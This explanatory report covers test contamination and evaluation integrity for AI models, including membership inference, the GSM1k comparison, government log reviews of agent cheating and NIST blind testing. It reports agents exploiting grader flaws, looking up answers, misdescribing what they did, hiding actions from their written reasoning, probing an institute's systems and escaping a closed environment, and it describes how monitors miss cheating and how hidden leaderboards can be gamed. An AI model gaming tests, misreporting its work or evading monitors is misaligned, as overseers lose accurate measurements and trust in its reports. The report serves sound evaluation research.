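Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known method called Min-K%. The tester calculates the model's probability for every token in the text, then averages the log probabilities of the 20% least likely tokens. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, while a text from the training data contains fewer. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the tester concludes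 that the model trained on the text.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the method had an average AUC of 0.72, which means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would rank them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse on short texts, on texts that appeared rarely in the training data and on models with more training data. Test questions are often short, and a leaked one may appear only a few times among trillions of tokens.

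Even 0.72 may be too high. Shi and colleagues used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as the texts in the training data, and pages about events from 2023 onwards as the texts outside it. Zhang and colleagues objected that old and new articles differ in subject and style, so a method can tell them apart without detecting any memory of the text. Institutes would face the same problem if they compared a suspect task with one written after the model's release.

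Their main objection, which applies to every method of this kind, is that a tester can only learn how often the method raises a false alarm about a text by training the same model without that text and checking whether the method still flags it. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) starts from the same restriction, that an auditor with one deployed model cannot train the extra models the strongest methods rely on.

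Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these methods often raise false alarms on items the model never saw if they resemble items it did see. A private security exercise in a common format could easily be flagged this way. Detection is even harder with newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that most methods do little better than guessing on such models.

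### GSM1k, a new copy of a public mathematics test

A tester who sees only a model's answers can compare its score on public questions with its score on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. The best-known comparison used GSM8k, a suite of school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some had trained on the questions.

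That year a team at the data company Scale AI created a matching suite called GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve and had to invent a new one that took that many steps. The writers could not use language models, and their problems could require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The team commissioned problems with each number of steps in the same proportions as in GSM8k.

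Reviewers checked every problem, and then another person solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, the team threw the problem out. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final quality check. The answers still tended to be slightly larger numbers than in GSM8k, which can make problems harder for language models, so the team removed another 170 problems to match GSM8k's distribution, leaving 1,205. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem.

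The team then checked how well the two suites matched. People shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. The team also tested two models trained only on data from before GSM8k's release and found little difference between their scores on the two suites. This last check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2 XL, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either suite.

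Between April and July 2024, the team tested about 60 models. They repeated the tests with a second prompt, which used worked examples from outside GSM8k and worded the answers differently. The table shows a selection. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems. The drops are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | GSM8k (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop in points | Drop with second prompt |
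|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points. Almost all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, which is more convincing than a drop in any single model. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, showed no clear drop. Even the models with large drops solved many new problems, and Phi-2, for instance, solved half.

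The last row shows how much the result can depend on the prompt. DeepSeekMath scored 18.7% on GSM8k with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second. It did 3 points better on the new problems than on GSM8k with the first prompt but 6 points worse with the second, so a tester who had used only the first would have found no sign of a problem. The scoring program marked correct answers as wrong if they were not in the expected format, which probably explains most of the low score with the first prompt.

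Zhang and colleagues offered two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They favoured the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company was unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can have trained on every question in a public test and still show no drop on new ones.

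A drop does not prove that the questions leaked, either. The team found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the size of a model's drop and the probability it assigned to the text of GSM8k. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on synthetic step-by-step solutions, which may have carried information about GSM8k without the questions themselves. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, but the models' scores hardly dropped.

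The team kept GSM1k private at first, but it had to send the problems to companies such as OpenAI to test their models. As a precaution, it withheld a small number of finished problems from everyone. It also committed to publishing the suite by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

GSM1k is large by the standards of government suites, and a comparison of this kind needs that size. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the model solves about 80% of the tasks, each set needs about

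*n* = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 2.5 / *d*²

tasks, where *d* is the drop as a fraction. For a drop of 8 points, *d* = 0.08 and *n* is about 390.

| Tasks in each set | Smallest drop the tester can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 40 | 25 points |
| 100 | 16 points |
| 285 | 9 points |
| 390 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |
| 6,300 | 2 points |

Comparing GSM1k's 1,205 new problems with 1,319 old ones could reliably detect drops of about 4.5 points at this level of ability. A suite of 285 tasks, the size of CTF-Archive, would need another 285 matching tasks to reveal a drop of 9 points. With 40 tasks in each set, a tester would probably miss a leak that had raised a score from 60% to 80%. Running the model repeatedly on the same tasks helps only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in each set.

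*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, October 2026), an audit of agent tests, ran into this limit. It matched problems from SWE-bench Verified with other fixed bugs of similar age, length and complexity from the same code repositories. Models had to name the files that the real fix had changed, without seeing the code. A model that does this much better on the benchmark's problems than on the matched bugs may remember them.

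The auditors removed about half of the 199 pairs because at least one of the two problem descriptions revealed a file name. On the 100 pairs left after one further exclusion, GPT-4.1 had a correct file among its first three guesses for 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the comparison problems. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap ran from −3 to +23 points, so the result was inconclusive. Matching the problems made the comparison fairer but not more precise, since two unrelated sets of 100 problems would have given an equally wide interval. The comparison problems were also public, so GPT-4.1 may have trained on those too.

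Yang and colleagues also examined whether answers could leak in nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, through training, retrieval during the test, or the test software. They rated none of the 27 combinations of set-up and route as closed. That rating required complete evidence that the route was blocked, so its absence often reflects missing records. They confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all through the test software.

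### How far leaks raise scores

The damage from a leak depends on how often the questions appear in training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a suite of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to near the maximum.

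The models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell almost to zero. A tester who can see only a model's answers could therefore check a suspect task by changing its numbers and running it again. The gains also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved the scores of models trained on few or no copies of the test.

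Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest of these models had 344 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading models, so 100 copies is not a safe limit for other models. However, additional training on fresh text weakened the effect.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that training on leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. They divided the 250 questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into two halves. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were rewritten versions of questions from the first half. The contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the second half than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean model got worse late in training.

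They describe four rewritten versions of a question per 10,000 training examples as a realistic amount of contamination. But they estimated that rate from MBPP, whose simple exercises resemble much ordinary code, and they found no natural matches for MuSR itself in the data they searched. The rate for an unusual private suite could therefore be close to zero, while a suite of standard programming exercises might be contaminated even if nobody had leaked it.

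Comparing scores on leaked and private questions can miss a leak, because training on the leaked questions can also raise scores on the private ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, its score rose from 66% to 88% on that half and to 87% on the other. A tester comparing the halves would have seen a gap of less than one point and missed an increase of more than 20. But on MBPP, exact copies raised the score by 17 points on the copied half and only 2 on the other, so the comparison would have revealed the leak.

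The same weakness affects GSM1k, because it was designed to imitate GSM8k. A model trained on thousands of similar problems would improve on both suites, and the gap between its scores would stay small. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a different test from the same field. If the model improves on the suspect suite but not on the other test, it has probably learned the suite's format more than the underlying skill. Their evidence for this pattern is limited, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the test they paired with MuSR, so a real improvement might not have shown up there.

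### Checks on private government suites

It is not clear whether CAISI, UK AISI or Singapore's institute runs any of these tests on its own unpublished tasks, or whether any of those tasks has leaked. The methods work best when an institute such as CAISI runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because it can then read every probability and look for a canary string. But that is also when it needs them least, because it has not sent the developer any questions. When an institute tests a model on a company's servers, it has to send the questions and may see only the answers. It would then have to compare the model's results on tasks it had sent before with its results on tasks it had never sent.

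An institute could prepare for this by splitting each new suite at random and keeping one part in reserve. A random split makes the two parts comparable without the elaborate matching that GSM1k required. But the reserve has to be large, for the reasons in the table above, and the institute can use it only once per company, because running the test sends the reserved tasks to that company. And if the model has learned the format of the whole suite, as Olmo 3 did with MuSR, both parts will give the same inflated score.

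Angulo and colleagues argue that outside probing cannot rule out leaked questions when a model's parameters are not public. They propose that testers publish a short record of contamination checks with every score and allow "unknown" as an answer. They reviewed 41 documents from AI organisations and researchers and found that none addressed all five types of contamination.

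## Answers obtained during a test: two government log reviews

Tests of agents show why Angulo and colleagues want contamination checks for every score, not just every suite. Even an unpublished task is open to solution contamination, in which an agent finds the answer during the test. CAISI found that agents had discovered an answer to a Cybench security exercise in a file accidentally left within their reach. Cybench is public, but the same mistake would compromise a secret task.

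An agent can also pass without knowing the answer by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which CAISI calls grader gaming. For example, a programming task may be meant to test whether an agent can repair a fault, while the scoring program checks only whether certain tests pass. An agent that passes those tests without repairing the fault still gets the point. Cutting off internet access helps prevent solution contamination but doesn't fix a flawed scoring program.

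Both problems depend on the model, its tools and internet access, the wording of its instructions and the files in the environment, all of which can vary between runs. CAISI learned only during its review that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. A new model may also find a shortcut that every earlier model missed. An institute therefore cannot certify a suite once and rely on that certification for later tests.

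### CAISI's search of its old logs

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported for CAISI on a search of the agency's past test logs. A log, or transcript, records what an agent wrote, what it did with its tools and what the tools returned. CAISI had far too many logs for its staff to read, so it had language models read them first.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three models reviewed each log. They received the score, the intended solution and a list of known forms of cheating for that suite, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and gave its reasons and the relevant message numbers. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating. These checks could remove false alarms but could not recover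 cases that the models had missed, so the percentages are lower bounds.

| Suite | Type of cheating | Share of logs | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% | GPT-5, o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% | o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% | o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Grader gaming | 4.8% | At least five models |

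CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, producing 2,490 logs. It found two cases of solution contamination (0.08%) and five of grader gaming (0.20%). These are shares of all logs, including those of failed attempts, so the shares of successes would be higher.

The averages hide differences between models. All five grader-gaming cases on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, so they raised its score by one percentage point and left the other four models' scores unchanged. That is less than the chance error on a suite of this size, about two points, but it could still change the order of two closely matched models.

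CVE-Bench had by far the highest rate, even though CAISI's version combines some of the public tasks with others that CAISI has not released. The agent has to use a known software vulnerability to cause a specific effect on a target server. On several of the 15 tasks, models caused the effect without using the vulnerability, and the scoring program accepted the result.

CAISI does not say whether the flawed tasks were public or private. Secrecy would not have helped in either case, because the models did not need outside information. It may let such flaws go unnoticed for longer, since fewer people can examine a private task. In a suite of 15 tasks, a single flawed one can change a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

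Failed attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the exercise, and no guess was right.

### The effect of instructions and tools

The 0.3% figure for Cybench applies only to the models and settings CAISI used. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports far more cheating on the same suite. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models web search tools and had each attempt 23 Cybench exercises once under each of three sets of instructions.

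| Instruction about cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes | Passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37%) |
| A plain ban | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (15%) |
| A detailed ban, with a warning of automatic failure | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (6%) |

The middle row leaves out one model that hardly attempted the exercises under that instruction.

Using the same denominator as CAISI, 78 of 506 runs without a ban (15%) ended in a pass that involved cheating, about 50 times CAISI's share. CAISI's instructions are unlikely to explain its low figure. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' standard instructions may have suppressed some cheating, but CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up answers. The newer models, the search tools and a broader definition of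 cheating are more likely reasons for the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheating if the agent had searched for the competition by name, whether or not it found a solution.

A model that cheats on an exercise may still be able to solve it honestly. With no ban, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 exercises, 11 of them with some cheating. Under the plain ban it passed 20, all without cheating. If a tester had counted the 11 as failures, the model would have scored 8 out of 23, well below its real ability. The researchers warn that differences of up to four exercises may be due to chance, but the gap between 8 and 20 is much larger.

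In a test of dangerous abilities, an underestimate like this could be worse than an inflated score. A tester who finds cheating should remove the shortcut and run the task again, if there is time.

The independent testing organisation METR (2026) had the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

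### UK AISI's count of attempted cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers five models on capture-the-flag exercises. It defines cheating as a shortcut that the rules prohibit or that falls outside the task's scope. CAISI's definition includes any solution that defeats the purpose of the measurement, even if nobody had told the model not to use it.

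AISI gave the percentages in a chart. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that they are based on 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the count for GPT-5.4, and the other counts below follow from the percentages.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating, out of 475 | Share |
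|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three standard errors, too large to be due to chance alone. But repeated runs on the same exercises are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The three OpenAI models are too close together to rank.

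AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and it thinks a developer's training methods matter a good deal. Kouremetis and colleagues found no link either. But CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. This difference may arise because the experiment's tasks were deliberately impossible, so even a strong model could not succeed without cheating. AISI once set an impossible task by mistake. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually set off a security alert by trying to reach AISI's test systems. AISI says no harm resulted.

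A language model also did the first reading for AISI, labelling both whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found. This test cannot show how well the monitor detects kinds of cheating that people have never noticed, and AISI presents its percentages as lower bounds. Long logs are especially difficult to review. Kouremetis and colleagues' judge model missed signs of cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious patterns and a human check.

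Asking the models whether they had cheated would be much less work than reviewing logs, but AISI found their answers unreliable. The models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI thinks it may have genuinely misunderstood them.

The models' written reasoning was not much better as evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning about the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a prohibited action in 40% of cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it could not check those two models. In other cases, the written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the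 action anyway.

### Attempts and published scores

AISI's percentages count attempts to cheat, many of which may have achieved nothing. GPT-5.4's rate of 14.1% therefore does not mean that its published score is 14 points too high, or even that the score is wrong. AISI's staff read logs by hand for all of its published capability evaluations. As far as AISI knows, its reported results include no successful cheating that went unnoticed.

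That assurance depends on the quality of the review, which people outside AISI cannot repeat without the private tasks and logs. The evidence is also narrower than AISI first suggested. The original post reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations, but AISI's list of posts now says "cyber capability evaluations", the only kind the analysis covers.

CAISI's percentages, by contrast, count solutions that its scoring programs had accepted, so they measure errors in its stored results. CAISI had collected the logs for various earlier purposes and does not link the affected logs to particular published scores.

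### Repairs to the tests

After its review, CAISI began running coding tests entirely offline. In cyber tests, it still lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. Blocking all internet access would have been safer, but it could make models look weaker than they are, because security specialists normally consult documentation and other references. CAISI also lists removing files that reveal solutions as one way to clean up a test environment.

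CAISI said it was adopting repairs to CVE-Bench by the suite's developers. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes two major fixes to the scoring and the tasks, both of which lowered agents' success rates. CAISI also rewrote its instructions to agents. The old instructions barred agents from using any information they had not been given, although CAISI considered it legitimate to download and inspect the target software's source code. The new instructions allow this and state that causing the required effect without using the specified vulnerability will count as a failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms in the log reviews.

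UK AISI allowed internet access in its cyber tests for longer. In August 2026, it disclosed that agents had used this access to act against real people and organisations. AISI had given them the access on purpose, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs as they happened and reassessed the design of its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of this work. Closed environments can also fail, and in July 2026 models broke out of one.

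Repairs make scores harder to compare over time. A model tested on the repaired CVE-Bench takes a stricter test than earlier models did, so a lower score may not reflect lower ability. An institute can rerun the older models if they are still available. If it has kept the logs, it can also search them for uses of the newly discovered flaw and correct the old scores, at least by removing passes that depended on it.

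Log review can put private tasks at risk. CAISI's reviewing models were more reliable when given each task's intended solution. If a reviewing model runs on a company's servers, the company receives the solution along with the task, which is more than it receives when its model is tested. An institute can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model may be a weaker reviewer. CAISI does not name the three models it used.

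The institutes can share their review methods without sharing any tasks. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and other testers on how to build and check log review tools. It also describes Inspect Scout, an open-source log review program that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs.

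## NIST's blind tests: data that developers never see

An institute that tests a commercial language model usually has to send its questions to the company that runs the model. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers send their software to NIST instead. NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see and publishes the error rates.

According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), NIST used to hold these tests every two to four years, but after companies asked for more frequent results, it began accepting software at any time in 2017. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) was the sixteenth edition in two years of one set of results. The program, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, was still taking new entrants in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated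 algorithm*.

### How the face recognition tests work

In a one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In a one-to-many test, it searches a database for the person in a photograph. NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* opens the one-to-one test to any organisation in the world, free of charge.

Developers submit a compiled program that uses NIST's standard interface, so they do not have to reveal how the program works. For a video test described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), they also encrypted the program before sending it. NIST first runs each program on a few validation images to check that it gives exactly the same output as on the developer's own machines. It then measures the program's speed and runs the full test.

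The software may not learn from the test photographs or contact a server (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). If NIST catches an organisation's program trying to open a connection, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

Each developer may submit one program every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to reduce how quickly developers can tune their software to the test data and to save computing time. In April 2025 NIST still had the four-month rule for its main face tests, but reserved the right to change it.

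NIST publishes error rates for whole image sets, particular groups of people and types of image, along with measures such as speed and memory use. It names the developers but does not release the photographs. It normally runs only each developer's two newest programs on a new image set. Older results stay in an archive, so outsiders can look up how an old program did on the old photographs, but usually not how it would have done on the new ones.

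### New photographs and stricter scoring

The main image set in NIST's 2019 search test held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. Developers soon came close to the maximum score on pictures of this quality. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports that the best programs, searching a database of 12 million people, ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1% of cases.

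In December 2020 NIST added two harder sets of photographs, one from airport immigration lanes and one from kiosks for registered travellers. Even the more accurate programs often had error rates above 20% on the kiosk photographs, because many faces were cut off at the edge or tilted sharply down. Grother and colleagues use the kiosk results to rebut the idea that face recognition is a solved problem, but they do not say that falling error rates prompted the additions.

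NIST can also make a test harder without new photographs by allowing fewer false matches. The 0.1% figure applies when a person will review the software's suggestions, so false matches do little harm. If only one in a thousand searches for people who are not in the database may return a match, the two best programs miss 3–5% of the people who are in it. This stricter limit separates programs that look almost equally good under the looser one.

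Some of the sets are nevertheless saturated. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk for the face recognition company ROC, Klare (2025) compared the ten best programs from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on police mugshots had hardly changed, but errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on immigration-lane photographs and by a factor of more than three on faces turned more than 45 degrees. Klare proposed measuring the mugshot results at much lower false match rates, although this would take far more data.

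Klare also asked what caused the remaining mugshot errors. They might come from identical twins, poor photographs or mistakes in NIST's own labels, and developers cannot look at the pictures to find out. NIST has found mistakes in its mugshot sets. In March 2020 it removed images that didn't belong there, including tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts, and every program's miss rate fell. A developer could have spotted these images in a public set.

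NIST had also used photographs from the internet in one set. In a later edition, NIST (2020) acknowledged that this set was "not truly sequestered", although developers did not know which photographs it contained.

### AITE, a blind test for general-purpose models

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies this approach to models that take both images and text. Outside organisations can take part by supplying models, or hidden data and a task. In its road map, NIST (2026) says it uses unpublished data to keep test material out of training data and to allow tests on material that its owners do not want to distribute publicly.

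Participants must sign an agreement and submit models that work with NIST's interface. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. It tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. The road map sets no limit on how often a developer may resubmit.

The table shows the first three tests and the scores of an open-source system that NIST calls Example Model 1, the only model on NIST's results page in mid-August 2026. Lower scores are better.

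| Domain | Hidden data | What the model must do | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images of electrical measurements | Give the probabilities of no dot, one dot and two dots | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
| Genomics | 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | Average of two error rates | 0.56 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Decide whether they show a public safety event | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.069 |

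The example model did worse than guessing on two of the tests. NIST (2026) scores the genomics test by averaging how often a model accepts faulty lists and how often it rejects correct ones, so lower scores are better. A coin flip would score about 0.50. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the model's 95% interval as 0.549 to 0.572.

For each quantum dot image, NIST (2026) takes the squared differences between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones, then averages them. A model that ignored the image and always answered one third for each state would score at most

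[(1 − 1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²] / 3 = 2/9 ≈ 0.22.

That beats the example model's 0.27, whose interval starts at 0.24. Outsiders can make this comparison using only the published formula, without seeing any of the images.

The public safety score is harder to interpret. With the weights that NIST (2026) specifies, it equals the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate. A single false alarm in 3,000 sets would therefore add at least 0.66, almost ten times the model's total score. Either the model raised no false alarms, or NIST calculated the score differently. The two error rates would show which explanation is right, but NIST does not list them separately.

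These results are weak evidence about AI in general because they come from one model and three narrow tasks. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data. It plans to add more complex tasks to each test as models improve. In its *AITE Overview*, NIST also promises to post the results of every submitted system and name the organisation behind it. This rule matters because developers can learn from a hidden test without seeing its data.

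### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden test

Each score tells a developer a little about the hidden answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 27 variants of a model, all of which guess at random. Each variant scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.24 percentage points.

The best of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 54.5%, or 4.5 points above chance, even though none of the 27 can answer any of the questions. On a new set of questions it would fall back to 50%. A developer who wants to look harmless on a test of dangerous abilities could report the lowest score instead.

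The developer can do better by combining the submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions. In a simple version, the developer reverses every answer in the submissions that scored below 50%, so that each submission is right slightly more often than wrong. The developer then takes a majority vote on each question. The table shows the expected results on 500 questions.

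| Random submissions | Best single submission, points above chance | Majority vote, points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 101 | 5.6 | 14 |
| 1,001 | 7.2 | 37 |

Picking the best of many submissions yields a smaller gain with each one added. The vote is much more damaging because it uses information from every score. Few developers would cheat so openly, but ordinary development can have a similar effect. A team that keeps only the changes that raise the score will keep some that helped only by luck.

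NIST's face tests are well protected against this. At one submission every four months, a developer would need almost nine years to make 27. The image sets are also large. One part of the 2021 test used 331,201 searches, and on that many yes-or-no questions, the best of 27 random guessers would beat chance by less than 0.2 percentage points. AITE's quantum dot test is much more exposed because it has only 641 images and no stated limit on resubmissions.

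The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before it released its Llama 4 models. Visitors to the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. A company could test several variants privately and keep the weaker results to itself. To show how much chance affects the ratings, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069.

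The 4.5-point figure does not measure Meta's advantage, because Meta's variants did not answer at random, some were probably better than others, and the Arena has no fixed set of questions. Choosing the best of several variants is a normal part of development, but the score becomes misleading when a company reports the result that led it to choose a variant as if it had tested only that one. A fresh test of the chosen variant would remove the effect of luck, and AITE's rule of posting every result would at least let readers count the attempts.

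### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Testers can also reveal less each time. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which needs a practice set that developers can see as well as the hidden set. For each submission, it compares the practice score *p* with the hidden score *h*:

- If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns *p*.
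- If they differ by more, it returns *h* plus a small random error and deducts one from a fixed budget.

The algorithm also adds a little randomness to the threshold, so developers cannot work out *h* by probing for the exact point where the answer changes. Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model scores 70% on the practice set. If its hidden score is 69%, the developer gets 70% and learns only that the scores are close. If the hidden score is 60%, the developer gets a figure near 60%, a warning that the model has fitted the practice set too closely. Once the budget runs out, the tester has to stop answering or collect new data.

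Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every score Thresholdout returns is close to the model's true performance on all possible questions. The required size of the hidden set grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, and roughly with the square root of the budget. In one experiment, the correct labels were random, so no method could be right more than half the time. After repeated use, the accuracy measured on an ordinary hidden set was above 60%, while the accuracy reported by Thresholdout stayed close to 50%.

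The proof assumes that the tester drew the hidden questions independently from the population of interest. The practice set need not resemble the hidden set, but if they differ much in difficulty, almost every submission will use up some of the budget.

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, needs no practice set. It posts a new score only when a submission beats the best posted score by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 2 points and a posted best of 70%, a submission that scores 71.3% leaves the posted score at 70%, while one that scores 72.6% raises it to 72%.

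In the guessing example, suppose the leaderboard starts at 50% and uses a step of 7 points. The chance that any of the 27 guessers will move it is about 2%. The majority vote fails too, because the developer can no longer tell which submissions scored above 50%. But a model that is truly 5 points better than the current leader probably won't move the leaderboard either.

The Ladder guarantees that the posted score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, even if developers choose each submission in light of earlier results. It guarantees nothing about the others, whose scores it does not reveal. Like Thresholdout, it assumes independently drawn questions. For *k* submissions and *n* questions, the possible error is on the order of

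(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

With 27 submissions, this comes to 27 points on 500 questions, 11 points on 10,000 and under 3 on a million, ignoring a constant factor. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the Ladder can do much better in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for a suite of a few hundred tasks.

### From face recognition to language models and agents

Both guarantees hold only if developers learn about the hidden set solely from the tester's answers, as in the face tests. The algorithms therefore suit open-weight models better than commercial ones, whose makers receive every question and so learn much more than a score would reveal.

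Some companies might hand over their models, as face recognition developers do. The method already works for other AI software. In a NIST competition to detect secretly manipulated AI models, the agency runs participants' detectors on a virtual machine without network access. But the leading language models need far more computing power than a face recognition program, and their parameters are among the developers' most valuable secrets. Specialised hardware might instead let a company run its own model without seeing the questions.

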